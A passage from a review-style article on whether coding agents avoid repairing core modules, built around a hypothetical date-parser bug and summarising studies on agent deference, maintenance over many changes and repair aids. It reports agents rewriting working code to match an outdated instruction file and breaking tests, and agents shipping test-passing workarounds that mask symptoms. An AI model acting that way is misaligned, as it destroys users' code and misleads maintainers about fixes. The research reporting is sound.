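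Controlled experiments show that existing code can strongly influence new code. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked four agents to add a function to a small web program for managing tasks. They tested six pairs of styles, such as returning a task's ID as a number or as text, and both styles in each pair passed the tests. With no similar functions to copy, the agents chose the same style as each other in 359 of 360 runs. When all the existing functions used the other style, the agents switched to it, again in 359 of 360 runs.

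The prompt in the second set of runs asked agents to follow the project's conventions, which makes this result less surprising. But agents did much the same without that request in four open-source projects. They copied the existing error handling in all 945 working solutions that the researchers could classify, and the existing response format in 355 of 417.

The agents mostly copied nearby code. In the task-management program, they adopted a style in 347 of 360 runs when three examples of it were in the part they were extending, but in only 13 when the examples were in a similar part elsewhere. This could help workarounds spread. If the billing company asks for a credit-note file that works like the invoice file, an agent might copy the day-and-month swap too. Zhu and colleagues didn't test this, because both of their styles were correct and the agents were writing new functions, not repairing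 core code.

Deference was also easy to override. In runs with two agents and two of the pairs, the researchers asked for a style that none of the existing functions used. The agents adopted it in 59 of 60 runs when a written rule gave it priority, in 38 when they were given an example of it, and in none when they had neither.

### When documentation and code disagree

Many projects have an instruction file, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which the agent receives at the start of every session. These files can become outdated as the code changes. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) tested Claude Code and Codex CLI on 40 small Python projects built for the study. In each project, the instruction file asked for one convention and the code consistently used another. For example, the file might ask for print statements where the code used a logging system.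 The agents then added a feature to each project.

The agents' choices matched the outdated file 90.1% of the time and the code 4.2% of the time. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex CLI rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, removing a median of 198 lines. The projects' original tests then failed in 17 of those runs. An agent that generally deferred to existing code or avoided the risk of breaking it would not have done this.

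Xu and Wu attribute the behaviour to models receiving the file as an instruction and the code as tool output. Models learn to give tool output lower priority so that hidden text in a web page or file can't redirect them. Mohammadi and colleagues found that agents followed a written standard over contradictory code in all 39 trials, even when the standard required worse code. Agents seem to put written instructions first, existing code second and their own preferences last.

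Xu and Wu then added a sentence to the user's instruction file. It told agents to follow "the conventions used in the existing code" when documentation and code disagree, and to report each inconsistency. The share of choices that matched the code rose to 91.4%, and Codex CLI stopped rewriting existing code.

The same sentence could also lead agents to avoid core code when the code is wrong and the documentation is right. If the billing company's instruction file specifies day-first dates but the parser reads them month first, an agent given the added sentence might treat the parser's rule as the convention to follow. Xu and Wu tested only projects in which the instruction file was out of date, so their results don't show whether agents can tell an established convention from a long-standing fault.

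### Human choice

People can keep agents out of core code through permissions, instructions and the choice of tasks. Permissions are the simplest case. Vaughan's *RepoProbe and Edit Bias* recommends that Codex CLI users let an agent explore a program in read-only mode before switching to a mode that can edit files. An agent in read-only mode can't repair the parser, so leaving the parser unchanged doesn't count as core avoidance.

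A project may also refuse all code written by agents. SQLite's developers state in the project's AGENTS.md file that they do not accept such code (Willison, 2026). They do accept agents' bug reports that include a reproducible test case, and they welcome patches that illustrate a possible fix. An agent could therefore find a bug in SQLite's core and write a correct fix, but data on merged changes would not show that it had.

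Instructions are harder to interpret because they can support both choices. The suggested instructions in OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide* tell agents to keep behaviour consistent across the whole application and to avoid "many tiny patches", which favours repairing the parser. But they also tell agents to preserve intended behaviour and to "gate or flag intentional changes", which an agent could take as a reason to add an optional day_first setting and leave the old rule in place for the other 39 modules. OpenAI gives the same instructions in its guide to GPT-5.3-Codex.

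Codex CLI's built-in instructions have a similar tension, according to a summary on Mintlify, a software documentation platform. Agents should fix the root cause, but also make minimal, focused changes and ignore unrelated bugs. With the date parser, fixing the root cause is also the smallest change. If the fix required changes to all 40 callers, the agent would have to decide which instruction mattered more. It might also treat the wrong dates in the payment reminders as an unrelated bug, because the customer complained only about an invoice.

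None of these sources measured how the instructions affect where agents make changes. But Gloaguen and colleagues found that when a bug had already been fixed, the wording of the instructions could have a large effect on whether agents edited the code at all.

The tasks people assign could make agents look as if they avoid core code, even if they don't. In *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026) examined 9,427 pull requests by four coding agents in 1,391 projects, up to August 2025. They counted roughly the top fifth of each project's developers as core, ranked by how many pull requests they had written or reviewed. Of the core developers' accepted agent pull requests, 21.8% were mainly for testing and 20.9% for documentation, or 42.7% in total. Other files seldom depend on tests or documentation, so these pull requests would look peripheral on a dependency graph,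 regardless of what the agent would have done with a harder task.

But the difference between the two groups of developers was small. Testing and documentation made up between 37% and 40% of peripheral developers' accepted agent requests. It may matter more that peripheral developers were responsible for 84% of all accepted agent requests. If they mostly work on less central files, their agents will too. Cynthia and colleagues classified developers and the purposes of requests, but not files, so we can't tell from their data whether this is true. The data are also more than a year old, and developers may now trust agents with more important work.

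### Telling the explanations apart

Researchers could use the billing program to compare the four explanations by changing one thing at a time. They would start with the version in which 40 modules use the parser, and with an agent that has permission to edit every file and an instruction to keep changes small. The table gives the effect that each explanation predicts on how often the agent repairs the parser:

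| Change to the experiment | Caution | Missing facts | Deference | Human choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the invoice file uses the parser | More often | Same or more often | Same | Same |
| The prompt lists the date each module expects and names three modules that already swap day and month | Less often | More often | Same | Same |
| A comment in the parser describes its date rule as an unreviewed draft | Same | Same or more often | More often | Same |
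| The prompt no longer asks for small changes | Same | Same | Same | More often |

The second change is the most informative because it should have opposite effects on a cautious agent and one that only lacked information. The list shows that the parser gives most modules the wrong date, and that repairing it will break three modules unless the agent updates them too. An agent that only lacked this information can now make the whole repair, but a cautious agent has more reason to avoid it, since the repair is riskier than it seemed.

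Cursor's remedy would be much less useful as a test, because it changes several things at once. It makes breakage acceptable, gives other agents the reason for the change, and serves as an instruction that core edits are allowed. If agents then changed core code more often, any of these could be the cause.

More than one explanation could apply to the same agent. It might miss the fault in the parser on one task, then find it on the next but still patch the invoice file because it was told to keep changes small. Researchers would need to compare the agent's logs as well as its patches, and check its instructions and permissions, before attributing the result to the model.

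## What happens to software that agents maintain over many changes?

A workaround can be harmless when an agent writes it and still make later changes harder. Researchers have begun to study agents making a series of changes to the same program, and agents generally do worse when they have to build on their own earlier work. The main cause identified so far is unrepaired faults from earlier changes. These studies don't show whether avoiding core code also contributes, because none compares a program whose core module was repaired with the same program given a workaround at its edge.

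### Three changes to the billing program

Suppose the billing company gives coding agents three requests over a few months, each in a new session:

1. A customer reports a wrong due date on an invoice. The agent leaves the date parser alone and adds the swap of day and month to the invoice file.
2. Another customer reports a wrong date in a payment reminder. The agent finds the swap in the invoice file and copies it into the reminder file.
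3. A new supplier writes dates as 2026-03-05, with the year first. The agent adds this format to the parser, which correctly reads it as 5 March.

After the second change, two files contain the rule that the day comes first, while the parser still contains the opposite rule. Two modules correct the dates the parser returns, and the other 38 use them unchanged.

The third change then produces wrong invoices and reminders for the new supplier. Both files turn 5 March into 3 May because they receive a parsed date with no record of its original format. The cleanest fix is to repair the parser's old rule and delete both swaps, which changes three files. If the first agent had repaired the parser, the third request would have required changing only one file.

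With n workarounds of this kind, an agent has to update n + 1 files. If it had a 90% chance of getting each file right, independently of the others, its chance of getting them all right would be 0.9ⁿ⁺¹, which is 90% with no workarounds, 73% with two and 31% with ten. The 90% figure is made up, and real chances wouldn't be independent. One search for the parser's name would list all 40 callers, but the agent would still have to read them to see which contain a swap.

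Workarounds don't always accumulate like this. The swaps cause no further trouble if nobody changes how the parser reads dates, and one thorough repair can remove them all. Old logic can also build up inside the core module, as it would with a series of "Guard-and-Go" patches.

### The same task from two starting points

An agent may fail the third task in a series because of the code it inherited or because the task is difficult. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated these causes by giving agents the same task on two versions of the code. They took 100 sequences of three changes from the histories of 50 Python projects. For the second and third changes, the agent started once from code with the developers' earlier patches and once from code with its own. The instructions, model and hidden tests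 were the same both times.

The October 2026 study compared 1,996 pairs of runs across five coding systems, each with two models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Agents solved the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own code. The gap was 4.0 points for the second change and 7.2 for the third. On the first change, where both runs started from identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the other direction, so chance is unlikely to explain the later gaps.

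The gap grew to 14.0 points when the tests from earlier tasks also had to pass. Pan and colleagues then split the pairs by whether the agent's own starting code already failed any of those earlier tests:

| Agent's own starting code | Pairs | Success from developers' code | Success from agent's own code | Difference on the new task alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −5.6 points |
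| Fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −7.6 points |
| Passes earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | −1.4 points |

(Success means passing the new task's tests and all the earlier ones.)

Part of the large gap in the second row follows from the definition, because an agent that inherited a failure had to repair it to succeed, without being asked to and without seeing the tests. But inherited failures also made the new task harder. In one project, an agent had to add a function that reads text from a string. It split the text into lines in a way that dropped the line endings, and its patch failed. On the next task, it found its own code, reused the same logic and failed again. When it started that task from the developers' code instead, it succeeded.

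When the inherited code passed all the earlier tests, the disadvantage disappeared. Pan and colleagues also removed tasks that the agent's earlier changes had already solved, and agents then did 2.7 points better when starting from their own code (95% confidence interval −0.5 to +6.1). This counts against the idea that workarounds quickly make a program harder to maintain. If many of the passing patches had contained harmful workarounds, agents should have done noticeably worse when building on them.

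But the projects may have been too small to show the harm. The median project had 1,744 lines of Python in 14 modules, so its most central module could have at most 13 dependents, not 40. The median developer patch changed 17 lines in one file. Each sequence also had only three changes, and 55 of the 200 later tasks were functionally unrelated to the earlier ones. A swap in the invoice file would do no damage if the next two tasks didn't involve dates.

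Pan and colleagues counted dependents, which is rare in this literature. They measured how many dependents each earlier agent change affected, relative to the developers' change, and found no clear link to later results. The estimate is very uncertain because only 36 tasks showed harm, meaning that the agent succeeded when it started from the developers' code but failed when it started from its own passing code. For each additional standard deviation in dependents, the odds of such harm could be anywhere from about a third lower to more than five times as high.

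A small change to this design could isolate the effect of core avoidance. Agents would start the same later task from one of two versions of a program, one with the parser fixed and the other with the swap in the invoice file. Both versions would pass every earlier test.

### Two ways to support Python 3

One of Pan and colleagues' cases shows how a patch that passes its tests can still cause trouble later. The project, parse_crontab, reads crontab entries, which tell a computer when to run a job. The first task was to make it work under Python 3. The code used xrange, which Python 3 had replaced with range, and it needed a new list of number types.

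The developers added a few lines at the top of the module. Under Python 3, these lines made xrange another name for range and defined the number types once for the whole module. Claude Code with DeepSeek-V4-Flash instead rewrote the old calls inside next(), the function the task used. Both patches passed the tests for this task and the next one.

Later commits from the project's history then added code that used xrange and the shared list of number types. The third task was to accept "sun", for Sunday, as the end of a range of weekdays. The agent solved it when it started from the developers' version, but when it started from its own, where the two names didn't exist, eight of the ten tests failed with an error in code unrelated to Sundays.

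This resembles the invoice workaround, because the agent fixed the places where the problem appeared and left out the definition that would have covered the whole module. But this isn't core avoidance, since the agent and the developers edited the same module.

The comparison also favours the developers' version, because the people who wrote the later code had defined the two names it relies on. If they had been working from the agent's version, they would probably have noticed the error the first time they ran the new code, and either defined the names or written `range` instead. That might have taken a few minutes. But every developer who added code to the module would have had to deal with Python 3 again, which a shared definition avoids.

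### Adding to the same feature

In many of Pan and colleagues' sequences, the later tasks are only loosely related to the same part of the program. *FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on sequences in which every change extends the same feature. For example, the first stage might add a function that starts a job, the second might add one that starts a job and waits for the result, and the third might add support for jobs with file input. The benchmark has 73 features with two to ten stages each, from 53 projects in four programming languages. An agent keeps the same session throughout a sequence and never learns whether it passed the hidden tests.

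The ten agents passed the first stage 62.7% of the time, but only 28.5% of their finished features passed the tests for the whole feature. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5.5, fell from 83.6% to 49.3%.

That drop doesn't prove that agents' code becomes harder to extend, because a large drop was likely anyway. The features have 3.6 stages on average, and an agent with an independent 62.7% chance of success at each stage would complete three stages about 25% of the time and four about 15% of the time.

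Agents passed a stage's new tests in 70.2% of cases when they had passed the previous stage, but in 22.6% when they had failed it. Wang and colleagues found defects carried over from earlier stages in 72.9% of the later stages that failed. In stages that followed a failure, agents missed the earlier error 94.9% of the time, and their own tests rarely covered earlier stages.

Still, the 48-point difference between 70.2% and 22.6% overstates the harm done by the earlier failure. An agent that fails one stage is probably working on a harder feature, and would do worse on the next stage even with perfect code to build on. In Pan and colleagues' study, the tasks with inherited failures were harder to begin with. Agents starting from the developers' code succeeded on 23.7% of them, compared with 54.3% of the other tasks. With the task held constant, inherited failures lowered success on the new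 task by only 7.6 points. The effect could be larger in *FEATUREARC*, where every stage depends on the ones before it.

Wang and colleagues report that agents broke existing behaviour in only 3.3% of the features whose new behaviour worked. The rate could be low because agents edit central code skilfully, or because they leave the old code alone and add new code beside it. To tell which, researchers would have to look at where the agents made their changes.

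### Does complexity build up in the core or around it?

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) examined the structure of the code as well as the test results. Agents wrote 36 programs from scratch and then extended them in three to eight steps, for a total of 196 steps. The instructions described only what each program should do, so the agents had to choose the internal structure and then build on it in later steps. None of the 15 models solved every step for any program. GPT-5.5 did best, with 14.8% of the steps fully correct.

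The researchers measured "structural erosion", which is the share of a program's complexity in functions that are already complex. They first give each function a mass:

mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through a function, which is roughly the number of decisions it contains plus one. Erosion is the share of all functions' total mass that is in functions with a complexity above 10.

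Suppose a program has one large function with a complexity of 12 and 36 lines, so its mass is 12 × 6 = 72. It also has five small functions with a complexity of 4 and nine lines each, so their masses are 12 each and 60 in total. An agent now needs to add logic with four decisions in 13 lines. It can put this in the large function or write a new one:

| | Mass of the large function | Mass of all other functions | Erosion |
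|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 72 | 60 | 0.55 |
| Logic added to the large function | 112 | 60 | 0.65 |
| Logic added in a new function | 72 | 78 | 0.48 |

Erosion therefore rises when an agent adds code to an already complex function, and falls when it adds simple code around that function. Workarounds spread over many small functions would lower erosion, at least until one of those functions became complex.

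Average erosion was 0.68 in the agents' programs and 0.34 in 473 open-source Python repositories. Erosion rose over time in 77% of the agents' attempts and in 53% of the repositories. Orlanski and colleagues say agents "tend to patch new logic into existing functions". If those are core functions, agents tend to change core code rather than avoid it.

But a complex function isn't necessarily a core one. In one task, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded the function main() from 38 to 240 lines over eight steps. It gave each of seven options its own pair of nearly identical branches instead of writing one shared helper. A program starts in main(), and other code seldom calls it, so it would be peripheral on a dependency graph. In another task, the function that searches a file for matches grew to 117 lines, and other parts of that program may well depend on it. Orlanski and colleagues didn't count how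 much other code depends on each function, so some agents in their data may have overloaded core functions and others peripheral ones.

Their figures on duplication are closer to what happened in the billing program. Duplicated code grew by 96% during a task, though the copies could be anywhere in the program.

The comparison with human code is also uneven. The agents built small command-line tools and services from scratch, and every step added a substantial requirement. The human data are samples of up to 30 commits per repository, and many of those commits must have been minor changes to a mature program. It is therefore unsurprising that agents' code changed more from one step to the next. The difference in erosion levels is harder to dismiss, because it was similar for hobby projects and for projects with more than 10,000 stars on GitHub.

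Instructions reduced erosion but usually did not slow its growth over successive changes. With a prompt that listed bad habits to avoid, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but its share of fully correct steps also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%.

### Would maintainers accept the patches?

Workarounds can accumulate only if they pass a maintainer's review or nobody reviews them. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) tested how much difference review makes. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review 296 patches by AI agents for tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The main analysis included only patches that had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an agent had written each patch.

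The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore reports the agents' results relative to this baseline, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. Even with this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agents' patches that passed the tests. The agents' average score was about 24 percentage points lower when based on the maintainers' decisions than when based on the tests.

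The maintainers rejected patches for three main reasons: the patch didn't properly solve the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for example because it was too long or ignored the project's standards. METR calls the first reason a failure of "core functionality", meaning the patch's main purpose rather than core modules. None of the categories records whether the patch was in the wrong place. A swap in the invoice file could count as an incomplete solution or as poor quality, depending on the reviewer.

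METR doesn't conclude that agents can't write acceptable patches. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer can usually revise a patch after a review. The models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, were released between mid-2024 and September 2025, and newer ones may do better. The maintainers also lacked the automated checks they normally use. But the result matters for the studies of longer sequences, in which no maintainer reviewed each change before the next. Such reviews would probably have kept some of the defects that agents inherited out of the code.

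### Are people editing old code less?

Some of the most widely quoted figures on long-term maintenance come from GitClear, which sells tools for measuring programmers' work and so has a commercial interest in the subject. On the page for *AI Copilot Code Quality* (2025), the company asks readers for their contact details so it can tell them about its products. In *Best Free Developer-Friendly Analytics*, it promotes a service that shows whether a team is updating its legacy code.

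The 2025 report covers 211 million changed lines from 2020 to 2024. Part of it concerns moved code, which Harding (2024), GitClear's chief executive, defines as lines cut and pasted into a new file or function. Programmers often move code when they turn it into a shared function, so GitClear treats moved code as a sign of reuse. According to GitClear's *Atlas of Developer Analytics*, moved code fell from 25% of changes in 2021 to less than 10%.

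A newer analysis by GitClear and GitKraken, which makes tools for the version-control system Git, is more relevant to core code. LeadDev's trade-press article *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) reports its results from 623 million code changes between 2023 and 2026. Changes that update or remove code untouched for more than 12 months have fallen by 74% since 2023. Duplicated code has risen by 81% since before AI tools became common, and new commits contain 35% fewer calls to other functions.

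We might expect this if agents left established code alone and built new code beside it. But old code isn't the same as core code. A report that nobody has opened for three years is old and peripheral, while a busy core module may have changed last week. The fall may also reflect growth in new code. If the 74% is a fall in the share of all changes, a near-quadrupling of total changes would produce it even if the number of edits to old code stayed the same. The figures also compare years rather than agents with people, and AI-assisted commits made up only about a quarter of the total, so part of the decline may have other causes.

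### Architecture after projects adopt agents

Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption*, used a stronger design to look for structural damage. They compared 74 open-source Java projects that had adopted coding agents with 77 similar projects that showed no sign of adopting them. Using monthly snapshots from six months before adoption to six months after, and from the same period for the comparison projects, they estimated how much more the adopters had changed than the others. This removes trends that affected both groups, but not the effects of other changes that adopters may have made at the same time.

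The researchers counted four "architectural smells", which are warning signs in a program's dependency graph:

- a group of components that depend on each other in a circle
- a component that depends on a less stable one
- a hub that has many dependents and also depends on many others
- a component that is too large and does too many things

Adoption increased the amount of code by 12.8% but had no clear effect on the number of code smells (an estimated increase of 1.1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about −8% to +11%). Smells per thousand lines fell by 6.7%, but Larsen and Moghaddam warn against reading this as an improvement, since only the amount of code clearly changed.

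If agents quickly damaged the architecture of established projects, this study should have found signs of it. However, it would miss many workarounds. For example, the invoice file already uses the date parser, so swapping the day and month there adds no dependency and creates no smell. An agent that avoided core modules might even create fewer hubs, because it would add fewer connections to those modules. Six months may also be too short for damage to appear, and the analysis failed most often on the largest projects, where a core module can have the most dependents.

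Larsen and Moghaddam cite an earlier study by He and colleagues, which found that code complexity rose by 41% in projects that adopted Cursor. They suggest that agents may be writing more complicated code within each module while leaving the connections between modules much as they were, but they didn't test this.

*Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) examined whether commits followed the rules that some projects write down about which modules may depend on which. Agent-assisted commits broke a rule 0.29% of the time, and other commits 0.16%. With only 14 violations among 7,480 commits, the difference could easily be due to chance.

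### How long does agents' code last?

Another way to judge code is to see how soon somebody changes it. Some studies found that agents' code stays unmodified about as long as human code, while others found that it lasts longer, or not as long. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, November 2026) shows that much of this disagreement could come from how researchers measure survival. The study follows 854,139 lines that agents and people added to 215 projects, and analyses them in 88 ways.

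Researchers who measure how long agent-written code survives have to choose whether to count lines or pull requests. If an agent's pull request adds 1,000 lines and somebody soon deletes them all, that is 1,000 short-lived lines but only one short-lived pull request. Researchers also have to decide whether a line that moves to another file has survived, and whether a renamed variable counts as a modification.

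The choice of statistical method can matter just as much. A single commit may modify hundreds of lines in one project, so those lines aren't independent evidence. One analysis compared human code with code from Devin, an agent that works with little supervision. When it treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 comparisons across projects found that Devin's code changed sooner. Only three did once the analysis accounted for lines from the same project changing together, which is no more than randomly shuffled labels would produce. Comparisons within the same project found no difference.

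The result varied less for agents that people supervise more closely, mostly GitHub Copilot. Their code tended to stay unmodified longer than human code under nearly every choice of analysis.

But long survival isn't necessarily a good sign. Code can last because it works well, because nobody uses it, or because people are afraid to change it. The swap in the invoice file might last for years if nobody repairs the parser, but would be gone within a week if somebody did. Even a correct repair to the parser could soon be replaced if the company needed to support another date format. Survival would be a more useful measure of core avoidance if researchers recorded how many files depended on each line's module and why somebody eventually changed the line.

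Rahman and colleagues also looked at who changes agents' code after a project has merged it. People made most of the modifications, however the researchers counted them. When an agent modified the code, it was almost always the same agent that had written it. So in projects like these, if an agent leaves a swap in the invoice file, a person will probably have to deal with it eventually.

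## What helps agents change core code when they should?

If the agent fixes the date parser itself, nobody has to look for swaps in the invoice and reminder files later. The agent has to consider changing the parser, know which modules use it and understand the fault. A test or reviewer that rejects the workaround also helps. Researchers have tested ways to help with most of these, but they usually measured whether agents solved more tasks. None of the results below separates edits to core files from edits to peripheral ones.

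### A separate planning step

An agent that starts editing straight away may never weigh the parser against the invoice file. *CodeTaste*, the benchmark of 100 large refactorings, tested whether planning first helps. The agent received a short hint, such as "Update test mocking dependencies", and wrote a plan. A fresh run of the same agent then carried it out. The benchmark's alignment score measures how closely the result matches the developers' refactoring:

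alignment = 0 if the patch breaks tests, otherwise the share of the task's rules that the patch meets

A task has 81 rules on average. About 18 check for code patterns the developers introduced, and about 63 check that patterns they removed are gone, so leaving old code in place lowers the score a lot. A patch that meets 60 of 80 rules scores 75% if the tests still pass.

| Model | Hint only | Hint, then plan | Hint, then best of several plans | Detailed instructions |
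|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 7.9% | 15.1% | 20.6% | 69.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.2% | 10.7% | 10.1% | 32.1% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | 7.2% | 9.8% | 4.2% | 34.4% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 7.0% | 3.4% | 7.4% | 30.5% |
| Qwen3 Coder | 2.0% | 2.1% | 2.2% | 10.7% |

Planning nearly doubled GPT-5.2's score and halved MiniMax M2.7's. The size of the gain is uncertain because there were only 100 tasks, and the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.2's score of 15.1% runs from 9.5% to 20.7%. A low score doesn't always mean bad judgment, because a hint of about 38 characters leaves room for many sensible refactorings. Asked to refactor a project's routing system, Claude Sonnet 4.5 restructured it on the server, but the developers had changed it in the web interface.

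In the task about test mocking, a plan helped GPT-5.2 follow a change through from shared files to the files that used them. The developers had replaced an outside package that 178 test files imported. Without a plan, GPT-5.2 updated two shared files and added an adapter that kept the old import statements working, so it left all 178 test files as they were. With a plan, it made much the same edits as the developers and met 60.9% of the rules. It changed the shared files both times, so this example doesn't show a plan overcoming core avoidance.

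Planning also has drawbacks. With a plan, patches by GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 Codex Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 became two to three times as large, and every model except GPT-5.2 broke the tests more often. In a task that only required replacing one type name throughout a project, GPT-5.2 met every rule without a plan, but with one it spent its $11 budget before finishing and met 78.9% of the rules.

In the "best of several plans" column, a language model that had read the full description of the developers' refactoring picked the closest plan. No such judge exists in everyday work, but a person who knows the project could do a similar job, and reading a plan takes less time than reading a patch of 1,700 lines. If a plan for the customer's complaint mentions only the invoice file, a maintainer can ask about the parser before the agent has written any code. (Cursor's division of agents into planners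 and workers also separates the two steps, without a person in between.)

### Information about dependents

An agent might be more willing to repair the parser, or at least do it more safely, if it knew which code the repair could affect. Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026), in *TDAD*, built a tool that maps each source file to the tests that exercise it, directly or through other code. After fixing the bug, the agent looks up the relevant tests, runs them and corrects any failures. The main experiment used a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified:

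| | No help | Test-first instructions | Test-first instructions and map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 31 | 31 | 29 |
| Patches submitted | 86 | 75 | 74 |
| Patches that broke a regression test | 26 | 25 | 25 |
| Regression tests broken | 562 (6.1%) | 799 (9.9%) | 155 (1.8%) |

Two tasks account for 390 of the 407 fewer broken tests in the last row. In one, the agent broke 12 tests instead of 322. In the other, it submitted no patch, whereas without help it had broken all 80 tests. The number of patches that broke something hardly changed. So the map may help prevent occasional large breakages, which matters for core code, but the evidence for a general improvement is weak.

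Alonso and colleagues suggest that agents given the map submitted fewer patches because they could see the risk. This explanation seems doubtful, since agents given only the test-first instructions submitted almost as few. In a second experiment, with another small model and 25 tasks, the map raised the number of solved tasks from six to eight. The study doesn't report whether the map changed where agents edited.

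For the date parser, such a map could backfire. It would lead the agent to the old reminder test, which expects 3 May and so fails after the correct repair. An agent told to fix every failure might then undo the repair and patch the invoice file instead. Besides the map, the agent would need permission to question the test.

Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?*, put similar information into the code itself. Their program adds a comment above each function to list what that function calls and what calls it. Agents see these comments whenever they search or open a file. In a small pilot, agents had rarely used an optional tool that gave the same information.

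The researchers turned off editing and asked OpenAI's Codex agent to name the functions that needed to change. Its guesses were slightly more accurate with the comments. On SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of similar issues, its top five guesses included all the right functions in 85.4% of tasks with the comments and 83.2% without them. On SWE-bench Verified, the figures were 63.1% and 61.9%. In a follow-up on the 80 Verified tasks where the two lists of guesses differed, a repair agent solved 48 with the list from the commented code and 38 with the other list. Lin and colleagues estimate that this gain would be about two percentage points across the whole benchmark. The comments added about 10% to the text the agent had to read.

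More detailed comments sometimes drew agents to the wrong shared code. In large projects, heavily used helper functions were named in so many comments that they dominated search results, and agents spent time in helpers unrelated to the bug. Listing only a function's callers avoided this in the larger projects but made agents slower and slightly less accurate in the smaller ones.

Finding the right code doesn't guarantee a better patch either. In *How Should Agents See Code?*, Sepidband, Shin and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code five kinds of map, including one that estimates how far a change would spread. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the agent's ten guesses included the faulty file for 71.7% of Linux bugs without the maps and 75.7% to 82.9% with them. But on 253 repair tasks from SWE-bench Pro, it solved 49.0% without the maps and 44.3% to 50.6% with them. The main benefit there was that the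 agent used 17% to 26% fewer tokens.

Teams can already supply this information with existing tools. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) describes CodeGraph, an open-source tool that lists everything that depends on a function, as well as the test files that cover a source file. It had 359,000 downloads in one month.

### Information about the cause

An agent can have a list of a parser's 40 dependents and still not know that the parser is wrong. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (Smytzek, Eberlein and colleagues, 2026) presents FORECAST, a tool that traces how a failure comes about. FORECAST runs failing and passing tests, records details such as which conditions were true, and lists the points where the failing runs differ from the passing ones, in the order they occur. It then adds this list to the bug report.

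Suppose one test gives the invoice file the date 05/03/2026 and fails, and another gives it 25/03/2026 and passes. Both dates go through the parser, but only 05/03/2026 makes `first <= 12` true. The list would therefore start with a line in the parser, ahead of any line in the invoice file.

With Claude Haiku 4.5, five agents solved an average of 48.5% of the 300 issues in SWE-bench Lite without the diagnosis and 70.9% with it. With Qwen3.5, the average rose from 31.2% to 56.1%. Most of the gain disappeared when the researchers reduced the list to locations. Agents in *SWE-sweep* also benefited more from a description of the problem than from line numbers.

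These gains are much larger than those from maps of dependents, but FORECAST needs a test that already fails because of the bug. The researchers used the benchmark's own tests, which agents normally can't see. Access to those tests probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because the agent that improved most already ran them. Each diagnosis took a median of 40 minutes of computer time. The results show that agents solved more issues, but not that they moved their edits closer to the source.

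Telling the agent to find the root cause would take far less work. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (Mohsin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) includes such an instruction as one of eight approaches to the same tasks. The agent must trace the failure back to the line "where the program's state first becomes wrong", predict which inputs will fail, and check the prediction before editing. It may not hide a bad result or write a special case for the example in the bug report. An agent that followed this instruction for the date parser would have to reject the swap in the invoice file.

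The other seven approaches included writing tests first, working in small steps, exploring the project before editing, and using no special method. Together, the eight solved 305 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, more than any one of them alone. Mohsin and colleagues don't give a separate score for the root-cause approach, so we can't say whether it beats the others. The combined figure also counts a task as solved if any of the eight patches passed the hidden tests, and in everyday work nobody can check that in advance.

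Another of their experiments is less encouraging. After submitting a patch, the agent had to audit it up to three times and reject any edit that only masked a symptom. It solved 184 tasks this way, compared with 189 in a single attempt without an audit. Between 78% and 85% of the audits changed no code. The audit prompt covered much more than root causes, and the model was fairly small (30 billion parameters), so a newer model might do better. But an agent that has wrongly traced a bug to the invoice file may well repeat the mistake when it checks its own work.

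The researchers also made the agent edit a different file or function on its next attempt if undoing its patch didn't change the result of its own test of the bug. This changed where the agent edited, but the agent solved only 225 tasks, compared with 221 with independent retries and 210 when the researchers assigned different locations in advance.

Specialised tools may produce somewhat fewer symptom fixes. In *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026), the tool Kumushi produced 129 root-cause fixes and 23 symptom fixes for security flaws, while Codex produced 119 and 34. The difference in root-cause fixes was not statistically significant, and Kumushi's patches contained unrelated changes more often than Codex's (28% compared with 22%).

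### Tests that reject the workaround

Agents often write a test for their own patch, but the test can share the patch's mistake. Mohsin and colleagues ran agents' tests on a fixed set of patches, and the tests accepted 30% of the incorrect ones. That fell to 12.6% after training that rewarded tests for catching incorrect patches. They also ran each test with and without the patch to check that the patch changed the result. This check helped overall, but it wouldn't reject the swap in the invoice file, because the invoice is wrong without the swap and right with it.

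A better test for this fault goes through a second caller. If the same typed date should also appear in a payment reminder, the test suite can check both:

```python
def test_invoice():
    assert invoice_due_date("05/03/2026") == date(2026, 3, 5)

def test_reminder():
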